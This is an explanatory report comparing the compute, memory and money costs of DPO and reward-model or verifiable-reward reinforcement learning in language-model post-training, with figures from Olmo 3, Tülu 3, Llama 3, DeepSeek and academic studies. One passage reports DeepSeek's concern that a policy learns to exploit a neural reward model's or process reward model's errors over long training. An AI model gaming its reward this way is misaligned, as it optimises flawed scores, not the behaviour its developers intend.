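Reinforcement learning took 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO in the final runs, a gap of about 113,000 GPU-hours. With development included, it took 21 times as many, and the gap grew to 1.35 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, DPO cost about $135,000 in total and reinforcement learning about $2.8 million. DPO accounted for 0.8% of all the H100-hours and reinforcement learning for 17%. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before both, took more than four times as many hours as DPO.

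Other evidence suggests that these proportions are not unusual. Developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs, according to Manning's *Practical Issues*, an appendix to a book on RLHF. It reports that the Tulu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7B scale. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up 10% to 23% of research and development compute at three large AI companies.

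### Synthetic data and checkable problems

The H100 totals exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. The Olmo 3 team generated data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and tested RL prompts, on the Frontier supercomputer. This took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD MI250X chips. Each chip has two processors, counted here as separate GPUs. Each processor is much less powerful than an H100, so adding these hours to the H100 totals would be misleading.

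Data generation used about 2.0 million kWh of electricity, at the 200 watts per processor that Morrison and colleagues assume. That is roughly comparable to, and by this estimate slightly more than, the electricity used by all the final training runs together, including pretraining. They don't divide the data-generation total among the stages, but much of it probably went to data for supervised fine-tuning, which used more than two million examples, many with long reasoning.

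Reinforcement learning also needs data preparation. Before training the 7B Think model, the team had the starting model write eight responses to each prompt and removed prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The final dataset had 104,869 prompts, so testing those alone would take about 840,000 responses. At 10,000 tokens each, roughly the average rollout length in the reasoning runs, that is 8.4 billion tokens, close to the 8.7 billion or so that the final 7B run trained on. For the 32B model, the team started from the same filtered prompts and did not repeat this step.

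An automatic check may use little compute during training, but somebody first has to build problems it can check. For many of the coding problems, other language models rewrote the problem, produced a solution and wrote tests. The team kept problems whose solutions passed more than 80% of the tests and deleted the failed tests.

The Olmo 3 figures are a much better measure of the compute used for long rollouts than of the compute used by a reward model. Most rewards came from automatic checks of math answers, code or instruction following. An existing Qwen3 32B model judged the responses to general chat prompts, which made up about 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts. The accounting does not list the judge's compute separately. The runs used a variant of GRPO without a critic or a KL penalty, so they needed no reference model. PPO with a learned reward model and equally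 long rollouts would probably have taken more GPU-hours.

### How much tuning does DPO need?

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026) reports the compute used for hyperparameter tuning at five model sizes. The study varied DPO's learning rate and $\beta$, the strength of its KL constraint. The main runs used about 259,000 pairs from Dolci, the preference dataset made for Olmo 3 Instruct, and a smaller set of runs used 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. All figures in the table except the number of settings are in H100-hours.

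| Qwen3 model | Settings tried on Dolci | Training | Evaluation | Training per setting | Training per setting, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 410 | 23 | 6 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 356 | 32 | 5 |
| 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 723 | 99 | 8 |
| 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 500 | 105 | 19 |
| 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 614 | 165 | 18 |

Including the Llama models but excluding crashed and canceled jobs, the study used 11,849 H100-hours, 29% of them for evaluation. An ordinary developer could use less compute for evaluation, because the team tested many intermediate checkpoints and used two AI judges.

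A poor choice of settings can undo the benefit of DPO. At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the supervised model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below the supervised one.

Developers can't avoid this search by copying settings from another project. For the 8B and 14B models, the best setting for Dolci was the worst of the nine tested on UltraFeedback. The best setting for the 1.7B model was also the worst for the 4B model. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

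Validation loss takes little compute to measure, but it is a poor way to choose settings. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the setting with the lowest loss averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on the benchmarks. Developers therefore need to generate and judge responses from each candidate, so tuning DPO requires generation even when the training itself does not.

Stopping runs with weak settings early saves compute. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking, at 0.63 for 14B to 0.90 for 1.7B. A developer could train nine settings to that point and finish only the best three, which would take the equivalent of 4.8 full runs instead of nine. For the 8B model on Dolci, training would take about 505 H100-hours instead of 947, although the early evaluations would use some of the saving.

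### Tuning reinforcement learning

No public study appears to have tested PPO with a learned reward model on such a dense grid of settings. The search is likely to be harder because PPO has learning rates for both the policy and the critic, a KL penalty, a clipping limit and a number of updates per batch. Trying every combination of three values for each of these five settings would take 243 runs, compared with nine runs for two settings. The choice of reward model can also change the result.

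Evidence from other reinforcement learning runs is consistent with this. In *Unlocking the Critic*, most runs with several updates per batch failed, and in Li's tests, scores varied widely across versions of GRPO. The rewards in both cases came from automatic checks, so neither result measures PPO's sensitivity in preference tuning.

Single test runs in research on scaling reinforcement learning (RL) can also take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, according to the online RLHF Book. The Olmo 3 team found that its RL experiments took too much time and compute to test every combination of data and algorithm. It tried datasets one at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, tested most algorithm changes on math alone, and occasionally checked the full mixture. The final RL runs for the first 32B Think model also lost at least a day of training to instability.

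 The DPO sweep for that model should have taken about 18 hours, but cluster problems stretched it over several days.

Developers tune a method more thoroughly when each run takes less compute, so the smaller development multiple for reinforcement learning is poor evidence that it needs less tuning. If the team had spent 34 GPU-hours on development for every GPU-hour of the final run, as it did for DPO, RL development would have taken about 3.9 million GPU-hours instead of 1.3 million.

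### When can a developer reuse a reward model?

Developers can reuse a reward model after the run it was trained for to filter training data, label pairs for DPO, choose among several responses or supply rewards for later runs. By the FLOP count, training an 8B reward model on 60,000 pairs takes three-quarters as much computation as a DPO run, or about 14 H100-hours at the same speed. Spread over ten runs, that is 1.4 H100-hours per run. Reuse saves much more on human labels, since $60,000 of labels comes to $6,000 per run.

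A reward model can also replace a judge that takes more compute to run. Suppose a 70B judge labels the first 60,000 prompts and the developer trains an 8B reward model on its judgments. At the hardware limits, that training takes 1.6 H100-hours. Scoring another 60,000 prompts then takes 1.1 hours instead of 18, so the reward model saves compute from the second round onward. However, it adds its own errors to the judge's.

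Choosing among responses is less efficient after deployment. If a service generates eight responses to every query and the reward model picks one, each query needs $32P$ FLOPs per token position instead of $2P$. After about 32,000 queries of similar length, the extra computation exceeds that of a DPO pass over 60,000 pairs. This method is therefore better suited to producing training data than to running a busy chat service.

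Reusing a reward model works best when later runs have similar prompts and policies, because its scores become less reliable on responses unlike its training data. Developers need some fresh labels to check for such errors, and training a new reward model for every run would eliminate the savings from reuse.

DPO also leaves a reusable dataset and model. Other developers can train on the same preference pairs, and the tuned policy can score responses through its log-ratio with the reference model. Each score takes one forward pass through each of the two models, which is twice the computation of a reward model of the same size.

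## Which methods do AI developers choose, and how far does cost explain it?

Compute costs influence which method developers choose, mainly by limiting how many experiments they can run and less through the price of a single final run. Meta used DPO for a 405B model, small teams have run PPO, and the Allen Institute for AI runs DPO first and then reinforcement learning. Some developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than earlier preference-tuning runs cost.

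### From InstructGPT to Llama 3

OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT in early 2022, more than a year before the DPO paper appeared, so it was not choosing between the two. OpenAI said it used a 6B reward model for the 175B policy partly to save compute, and usually had only one contractor label each comparison to save money.

Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model took 4.9, and PPO took 60. PPO needed 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. The PPO figure is for a version that also trains on some pretraining text, which OpenAI added because plain PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 3,600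 hours for the PPO run, although generation usually runs well below that speed.

PPO's overhead was low because the reward model had only 6 billion parameters. If the critic was the same size, DPO on the same policy would have needed only about 3% less memory than PPO. One DPO pair would have needed about 30% more FLOPs than one PPO rollout. DPO's main saving would have come from not generating responses during training.

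Meta's Llama 2 followed in 2023, and Li cites it alongside InstructGPT as an example of reward modeling and then PPO. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that many other groups were struggling to build open versions of this pipeline when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. Most models that developers called "aligned" had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

DPO did not spread immediately, even though it needed less compute. Lambert recalls that developers took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked. He credits Zephyr-Beta, a 7B chat model from a small team at Hugging Face, and the Allen Institute's Tülu 2, both released that autumn, with opening up research on the method. The delay suggests that limited know-how, as well as limited compute, held developers back.

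Meta switched to DPO for the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the family, explains that Meta had tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. It also describes reinforcement learning algorithms as more complex, less stable and harder to scale. The report gives no scores or GPU-hours for these claims, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were or how much tuning PPO received.

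Meta still used a reward model after dropping PPO. It repeated its tuning process six times, collecting new human preference labels in each round. It trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, whose responses were closer to what the current policy would generate. To help choose data for supervised fine-tuning, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the best available model and used the reward model to select one.

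If the reward model is as large as the policy, generating and scoring those responses takes $40P$ to $120P$ FLOPs per token position, compared with $16P$ for training on a DPO pair. Meta therefore still had to generate many responses, but could do so in large batches outside the training loop. It didn't need a critic or have to coordinate generation with policy updates.

### What developers have run since

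The table compares Llama 3.1 and InstructGPT with later models whose developers have described their methods. The entries for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero come from later summaries, and the others come from the developers' own reports.

| Model | DPO stage | Reinforcement learning | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | No | PPO | Trained 6B reward model |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Yes, in six rounds | None | No RL reward, but a trained reward model selects data |
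| Tülu 3 (2024) | Yes | PPO | Automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | No | GRPO | Automatic checks of accuracy and format |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025) | No | PPO | Automatic checks |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct (2025) | Yes | GRPO variant | Automatic checks, plus an existing language model as judge for chat |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | None described | GRPO, followed by distillation | Automatic checks, plus the policy itself as judge |

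None of the five later models in the table uses a conventional trained reward model to supply the reward for its final reinforcement learning, but such models are still used elsewhere. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with an RLHF stage that uses an open 8B reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score the policy's new responses. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, an older public preference dataset whose human labels were ignored during training. The team therefore ran RLHF without training a reward model or paying for new labels.

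Using someone else's reward model limited the team's choice of prompts. The team also considered HelpSteer3, the dataset where the reward model separated preferred from rejected responses most clearly. But its prompts had broader, more complex instructions, and the reward model could not score the policy's new responses to them consistently.

Qwen's choice depends on model size. According to *Lecture 5*, from the same course on RLHF, the larger Qwen3 models are trained in several stages, much like DeepSeek-R1. The smaller ones learn from larger models, first by imitating their outputs and then by training on their own responses.

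### Specialists and distillation in DeepSeek-V4

In 2026, several developers began to train separate specialist models and then combine them. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes this as the latest of four periods. The first was InstructGPT's single pipeline, the second was DPO followed by verifiable rewards, and the third was the large-scale reasoning training that came after DeepSeek-R1.

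*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a detailed example. DeepSeek first trains specialists in areas such as math and coding with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. More than ten of them then teach one final model through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

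Here $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$, and $w_i$ is that specialist's weight. A scalar reward model gives one number for a whole response, while a specialist gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment at each position.

If one specialist model processes each response, distillation takes about $10P$ FLOPs per token: $2P$ for generation, $2P$ for the specialist and $6P$ for the update. That is less than the $14P$ for critic-free RL with a reward model, but DeepSeek has to train all the specialists first. The largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token.

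DeepSeek could have used less memory by comparing only the probability of the token the model wrote. It says this makes the gradients noisy and often destabilizes training, so it compares probabilities across the full vocabulary. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every specialist's output would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stores the 7,168 values that enter each specialist's last layer and recomputes the output from them when needed, which cuts storage by a factor of at least 14 at the same precision. It keeps the specialists' weights in shared storage and loads them on demand.

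*K2-Horizon* (2026) also describes separate reinforcement learning runs for experts in areas such as tool use, search and reasoning. The number of rollouts per prompt ranges from 8 for instruction following to 128 for tool use, and each batch contains 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts. With a limit of 128,000 tokens per rollout, a batch of 2,048 could contain up to 262 million tokens, while Tülu 3's entire PPO run could have generated at most 307 million. Most rollouts will be well below the limit, and in tool-use tasks some of the text comes from the tools.

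### Do large laboratories use RLHF and small ones DPO?

The pattern of large developers using PPO and small teams using DPO fits 2023 better than 2026. By 2023, OpenAI and Meta had used PPO, while small teams were only beginning to tune models with DPO. Meta departed from this pattern in 2024 when it used DPO for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly released models, after using PPO for that model's predecessor.

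Some smaller projects are counterexamples too. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a February 2025 reproduction of DeepSeek's approach that *Lecture 5* calls minimalist, used ordinary PPO with a critic, although GRPO would have needed less memory. It also dropped the KL penalty, so it needed no reference model. By the memory count, two trained models and no frozen ones need 32 bytes per parameter, compared with 36 for standard PPO.

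Small research teams can also run reinforcement learning by using small models or adapters. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used LoRA adapters for both DPO and GRPO, with one H100 for DPO and four for GRPO.

Some developers use both methods in sequence. The Allen Institute ran DPO and then PPO for Tülu 3, and DPO and then a GRPO variant for Olmo 3. In Tülu 3, it used DPO for general preferences, which can't be checked automatically, and PPO for tasks such as math problems with known answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the team found that DPO improved reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning could achieve and gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. For Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO also trained the model to answer briefly, and its answers stayed brief after reinforcement learning.

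### Stated reasons

Developers give these reasons for particular choices. The R1-Zero entry relies on *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which quotes the first version of DeepSeek's report.

| Developer and model | Choice | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | A 6B reward model, not a 175B one | Less compute and more stable training |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | DPO over PPO | Less compute, better results, more stable and easier to scale |
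| Allen Institute, Tülu 3 | DPO over PPO for preference tuning | Cheaper to iterate with limited resources, and reward models are hard to evaluate |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | DPO before reinforcement learning | Better results |
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | Automatic checks over a neural reward model | The policy may exploit a neural reward model's errors |
| DeepSeek, V4 | The policy as judge, not a scalar reward model | Less human annotation and more robust scores |

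Compute is given as a reason in three of the six rows, each time alongside another reason. The table can't show how much each reason mattered, and developers may leave out reasons they would rather not publish, such as a shortage of engineers.

### Final runs and repeated experiments

Meta could easily have afforded a PPO run for its 405B model. Pretraining took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. A PPO run with 300,000 rollouts (about as many as Tülu 3 used) of 1,000 tokens each, and with all four models at 405B, would have taken about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or less than 0.01% of pretraining. Slow generation would have made PPO's share of GPU time higher, but probably not enough to make a single run too expensive. Memory would have been a larger obstacle. The four models need about 14.6 TB, which would fill 183 GPUs with 80 GB each, while DPO needs half as much.

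The Allen Institute could also have afforded PPO for Tülu 3. At $2 per H100-hour, its PPO test run would cost about $900, compared with $64 for DPO. *Tulu 3* gives the expense of iterating as the reason for using DPO in most preference-tuning experiments. At those rates, 1,000 experiments would cost about $900,000 with PPO and $64,000 with DPO, so a developer that can afford one PPO run may still be unable to afford the runs needed to find settings that work well.

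DPO experiments use less compute, so a team with a fixed budget can tune DPO more thoroughly than reward-model-based RLHF, which affects comparisons of quality. Meta says that DPO used less compute and performed better, but the lower compute use may partly explain the better performance.

### Quality, stability and staff

Quality alone does not explain which methods developers choose. Meta found DPO better, the Tülu 3 team found DPO and PPO about equal, and the 13B study by Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly better. Meta may have reduced the main weakness of offline DPO by using recent responses in every round. Model size may also matter, since Li found that the ranking of tuning methods changed between 3B and 7B. A developer that chooses a method based on small experiments may therefore choose the wrong one for its largest model.

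Meta's stability argument is plausible, but DPO also caused problems. The loss made some Llama models repeat text at the end of a response or stop abruptly. Meta suspected the formatting tokens that appear in both responses of a pair, because the loss pushes the probability of the same tokens up in one response and down in the other. Meta excluded those tokens from the loss and added a supervised loss on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response from becoming less likely. These fixes are much simpler than maintaining a critic and a generation system.

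None of these developers reports how many staff hours each method took, so it is hard to separate the effect of engineering work from that of compute. The move to reasoning models offers an indirect test, because a developer that has built a system for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reuse much of the software for preference tuning. If engineering work had been the only obstacle to using reinforcement learning there, one would expect such developers to drop DPO. DeepSeek-V4 fits that prediction, since it uses reinforcement learning for tasks that can't be checked automatically. Olmo 3 fits it only partly, because the Allen Institute added an AI judge to its reinforcement learning but kept the DPO stage.

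### Verifiable rewards cost more, not less

Replacing a reward model with an automatic check saves little computation or memory by itself. In critic-free RL with models of equal size, it cuts computation by 14%, from $14P$ to $12P$ FLOPs per token, and memory by 10%. Training still requires generation, which Besta and colleagues identify as the bottleneck in both PPO and GRPO.

Reasoning tasks also need much longer responses. Olmo 3's were about ten times as long as Tülu 3's PPO test allowed. The Allen Institute had judged PPO less economical than DPO for preference tuning, but a year later its final reinforcement learning runs for the two 7B Olmo 3 models took about 8 and 22 times as many H100-hours as the Tülu 3 test, which used an 8B model.

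The difference was probably in how much the extra compute improved the model. In the Tülu 3 test, PPO's extra GPU-hours produced no improvement over DPO. *Olmo 3* reports gains from adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DPO. The team then continued its best 32B run for about 113,000 more GPU-hours, worth roughly $226,000 at its assumed price, and the model improved further. Developers seem to accept expensive rollouts when the reward is reliable enough for the model to keep improving over long training.

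DeepSeek said it used automatic checks in R1-Zero because the policy can learn to exploit a neural reward model's errors over a long training run, which supports this explanation. It also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution, because steps were hard to define and to check, and it expected the policy to exploit these scores too. Cost played some part, since retraining the reward model would have added work, but the main concern was whether the scores could be trusted.

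For tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek-V4's training uses scoring rubrics and has the policy itself evaluate responses, while reinforcement learning also improves its judging. This removes the need for a separate judge, which at 1.6 trillion parameters would take 3.2 TB of memory in 16-bit precision. DeepSeek says that the model's reasoning makes the scores more robust and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. It does not give the memory saving as a reason. Generating written judgments also takes time that a scalar reward model does not need, so DeepSeek may have used more computation to reduce human labeling.

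### What closed developers have not disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published full post-training recipes for their current flagship models. Outsiders don't know how large their reward models are, whether they train critics, whether they include a DPO stage, or how many GPU-hours each stage takes. InstructGPT is well documented, but it is four years old and predates DPO, so it can't show how OpenAI weighs DPO against PPO.

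Lambert and Timbers write that in 2024 closed developers were using many stages of RLHF, while open recipes were settling on DPO followed by verifiable rewards. Both work on post-training, so they may well be right, but their statement is a one-line summary without supporting documents. Interconnects published notes from the same conversation and says the notes came from slides made with AI assistance and are mostly useful for discussion.

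OpenAI offers DPO to its customers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), outside researchers used this service to tune GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs for three epochs. DPO suits this service because the customer can upload a fixed dataset and OpenAI can predict how much computation the job will take. With PPO, the customer would also have to supply or choose a reward model, and the computation would depend on how much text the policy generated. DPO could therefore be a good product even if OpenAI never uses it to train its own models.

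## What can an academic group afford to run?

A typical academic researcher can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. That is enough to tune an 8B model with DPO several times, or to run reinforcement learning with adapters or without a critic. Ten PPO runs as long as the one in the Tulu 3 comparison would occupy those four GPUs for seven weeks to four months, so time limits most groups more than memory does.

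### How many GPUs do academics have?

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, most of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common cards were the RTX 3090 (24 GB), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB), so the memory of four GPUs could total anywhere from 96 to 320 GB. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

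Scheduling and networking also restrict what academic groups can run. Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Forty-one percent of respondents could not run a job across several machines, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their cluster three out of five or lower.

The survey is small and was shared through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so researchers unhappy with their clusters may have been more likely to answer. It remains influential, as *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) relies on a 2024 survey with the same figures.

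A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar number. It covered thousands of conference papers from 2022 to 2024 and included a survey of 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Academics led about three-quarters of the papers, but the figure also includes work from companies, and only one paper in six gave a GPU count.

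Published GPU counts are also often too low. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the number the author gave them for 140 papers, and in 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper indicated. Some authors said they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper.

GPU counts in papers from language-processing conferences are rising slowly, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Single-GPU papers have become less common and papers with 3 to 16 GPUs more common, but papers with more than 32 remain rare. By 2025, the A100 was the GPU that authors reported most often.

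Shared clusters give researchers more GPUs than their own group could buy, but access is uneven. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, usually in machines with four GPUs each. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that nine German academic clusters grant access on a simple request, twelve require a peer-reviewed proposal, and ten serve only particular research groups.

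From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities in the United States had about 71% of the users of national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college's only GPUs were four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer. A Swiss initiative, by contrast, was preparing 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

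### What fits on which machine?

The table applies the earlier memory counts to 8B models. Both kinds of reinforcement learning also use an 8B reward model, and PPO adds an 8B critic. The numbers are for training with Adam in mixed precision, rank-16 adapters where LoRA is used, responses of about 2,000 tokens, activation recomputation and every model split evenly across the GPUs. The first column excludes activations, logits and the KV cache.

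| Method | One 24 GB GPU | One 80 GB GPU | Four 80 GB GPUs | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, full training (144 GB) | No | Only in lower precision, with saved reference probabilities | Yes, 36 GB each | Yes, 18 GB each |
| DPO with LoRA (17 GB) | With a 4-bit base | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critic-free RL, full training (160 GB) | No | No | Yes, 40 GB each | Yes, 20 GB each |
| Critic-free RL with LoRA (33 GB) | With 4-bit models and few rollouts at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
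| PPO, full training (288 GB) | No | No | Only with offloading | Yes, 36 GB each |
| PPO with LoRA and two base copies (33 GB) | With 4-bit models and few rollouts at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Full PPO is the only method in the table that needs more than four 80 GB GPUs. On four, its models would take 72 GB per GPU, leaving 8 GB for everything else. A group could still run it on four by moving idle models to main memory or by using a smaller critic and reward model.

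Reinforcement learning fits on a 24 GB card, but tightly. Two 4-bit base models and the adapters take about 13 GB. Eight rollouts need another 2 GB of KV cache, and the update needs roughly 2 to 4 GB. A separate inference engine with its own copy of the policy would use most of the remaining memory.

Large batches can raise memory use well above these figures. Hwang and Kim, at the Korean university KAIST, trained a 3B and an 8B policy against public reward models using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Peak GPU memory was 73.8 GB for the 3B policy and 77.9 GB for the 8B one. The larger policy needed only about 4 GB more, so most of the memory must have gone to the text in each batch rather than to the models. A group whose GPUs have less memory could process fewer responses at once, but training would take longer.

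Finding settings that let a model fit in GPU memory takes some effort. Khandelwal and colleagues tested five language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on four types of GPU. With default settings, 9 of the 20 model-GPU pairs did not fit in memory, even with several GPUs. All 20 fit after the team searched through combinations of sharding, offloading and activation recomputation. The best combination was also 2.3 times as fast as the median one. These were pretraining tests, but the same memory-saving methods work for preference tuning.

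### The price of one run and of ten

The table shows the cost of runs like those in the Tulu 3 comparison, at 4 node-hours for DPO and 56 for PPO, again with eight H100s per node. It uses the Olmo 3 team's rate of $2 per H100-hour, although rental prices vary with the provider and contract length.

| Experiment | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on four H100s | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
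| One DPO run | 32 | $64 | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Ten DPO runs | 320 | $640 | 3.3 days | 8 days |
| One PPO run | 448 | $900 | 4.7 days | Up to 12 days |
| Ten PPO runs | 4,480 | $9,000 | 47 days | Up to 117 days |

The last column assumes that training takes 2.5 times as long on an A100 as on an H100, the ratio Khandelwal and colleagues measured for a 6.9B model on four GPUs. PPO should slow down less than DPO because it also generates text during training, and generation speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where the two cards are closer.

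A cost of $900 is small next to a researcher's salary, but most of the academics in the 2024 survey could not have spent even $64 on cloud computing and had to fit their runs into a shared cluster. Many clusters limit the length of a job. Under a 48-hour limit, a DPO run would finish in one job, while the PPO run would need three jobs on four H100s or up to six on four A100s. If each job waited two days in the queue, queueing could take as long as training.

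Buying hardware is cheaper than renting it by the hour only if a group keeps it busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight 80 GB A100s at under $200,000 in 2024, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. Over five years of constant use, the owned machine costs about $0.57 per GPU-hour, before electricity and staff, and the reserved one $1.86. Both costs are fixed, so owning is cheaper than reserving at any level of use. The cost of hourly rental depends on use, so at $2 per GPU-hour, owning is cheaper only if the machine runs more than about 29% of the time. A lower hourly price for the older A100s would raise that threshold. Few groups can be sure of keeping their GPUs that busy, which is one reason universities pool them.

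The 448 GPU-hours are also high for an academic experiment. The PPO run in *AlpacaFarm* took under 16 A100-hours because it stopped early. Hwang and Kim trained an 8B model on math problems with critic-free RL in about five hours on eight A100s, or 40 GPU-hours. They used automatic checks instead of a reward model and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Ten such runs would take about four days on four A100s. A group that uses few prompts and short responses can therefore run a reinforcement learning sweep, though its results may not carry over to larger runs.

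### Four studies on small budgets

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two A100s. Each run took about 49 GPU-hours, or one day, after 30 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning. They used the RMSProp optimizer, which stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. In mixed precision, that would cut the memory for a 7B policy and its reference model from 126 to 98 GB.

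The team trained its smaller models for five passes over the data but the 7B model for only one, "due to computational constraints". This probably did little harm, since most of the smaller models had their lowest validation loss after the first pass. The team also tried fewer combinations of settings on larger models, with 48 for GPT-2 but only four for Llama 2 7B, and gave no reason. Trying all 48 at 7B would have taken about 2,350 GPU-hours, or 49 days on two GPUs.

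*OR Else*, from July 2026, had a much smaller machine. *OR Else* comes from researchers at two companies and the University of Texas at Arlington, who ran PPO and GRPO with a learned reward model on a single gaming GPU with 16.7 GB of memory. They made everything small:

- The policy was a 1B Llama model with LoRA adapters.
- The reference model and most of the reward model were frozen and stored in 4 bits. Only a small output network in the reward model, with about a million weights, needed training.
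- PPO's critic was a single extra output layer on the policy instead of a separate model.
- Each PPO run generated 2,000 responses of at most 128 tokens, for a total of at most 256,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of what Tulu 3's PPO run could have generated.

With the team's software, memory limited GRPO to two responses per prompt. Training used only about 4 GB, so the limit probably came from a brief spike in memory use elsewhere in the loop.

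Two responses are too few for GRPO to work well, because dividing by the group's standard deviation always gives them advantages of +1 and −1 (or ±0.71 with the sample standard deviation), however small the gap between their scores. The memory limit therefore changed the algorithm as well as its speed. *OR Else* cautions that its results may differ from those with larger groups.

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) reports full-parameter GRPO training of Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B on one machine with four 80 GB A100s. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company NovaCore, sampled 16 responses per prompt, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and used automatic checks instead of a reward model. Their machine matches the four-GPU column in the table above, where adding an 8B reward model would take another 4 GB per GPU.

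A full comparison takes a long time even on this machine. The study covers six training methods, two models, three tasks and three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), for a total of 108 runs. Each job could last at most 48 hours. If every run had taken one full job, the machine would have been busy for 216 days, so most runs were probably much shorter.

In the fourth example, Hwang and Kim's reward-model experiment, training the 8B policy took 11.3 hours with DAPO and 4.4 hours with their own method, PS-PPO. PS-PPO also cut peak memory from 77.9 to 45.7 GB, which would fit on a 48 GB card, but its average reward was slightly lower, at 7.85 compared with 8.13. These times probably leave out generation, as the paper's other timings do, so the saving over a whole run would be smaller.

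### What a small budget does to the evidence

Some researchers have reported how limited compute affected their experiments. Chen's team made one pass over the data, *OR Else* sampled two responses, and Santacroce and colleagues had no full PPO baseline.

Small differences are hard to confirm with few seeds. In *OR Else*, standard PPO reached an average reward of 0.195 (standard deviation between runs 0.110) and the new variant reached 0.500 (0.158), with three runs of each. A standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five runs of each and the same averages and spread, it would be about 0.01. Two more seeds per method would take little compute for a 1B model, but 896 more H100-hours per method for the PPO run in the price table.

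The reward model used to measure success in *OR Else* was also weak. It picked the preferred response only 60% to 61% of the time on its own training data, where guessing would get 50%. People may see no improvement in a policy that scores well with such a model. The team did not test the policies with human raters or a second reward model, and says that the reward model's scores should not be read as human preferences.

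Training with more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set. Yang and colleagues trained on most of each benchmark and tested on the remaining 50 math problems and 17 coding problems. With Qwen3-8B, their method beat the best alternative by about one point on each benchmark, but a single coding problem counts for almost six points. Repeating the training shows how much the results depend on chance during training, but not whether another 17 problems would give the same ranking.

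Limited tuning can also favour a new method over its baselines. In the same study, GRPO's learning rate was ten times that of three other methods, which may have caused some of its instability. It is unclear whether compute limits influenced this choice or Li's decision to test online methods only on small models.

### Does cost reduce independent research on RLHF?

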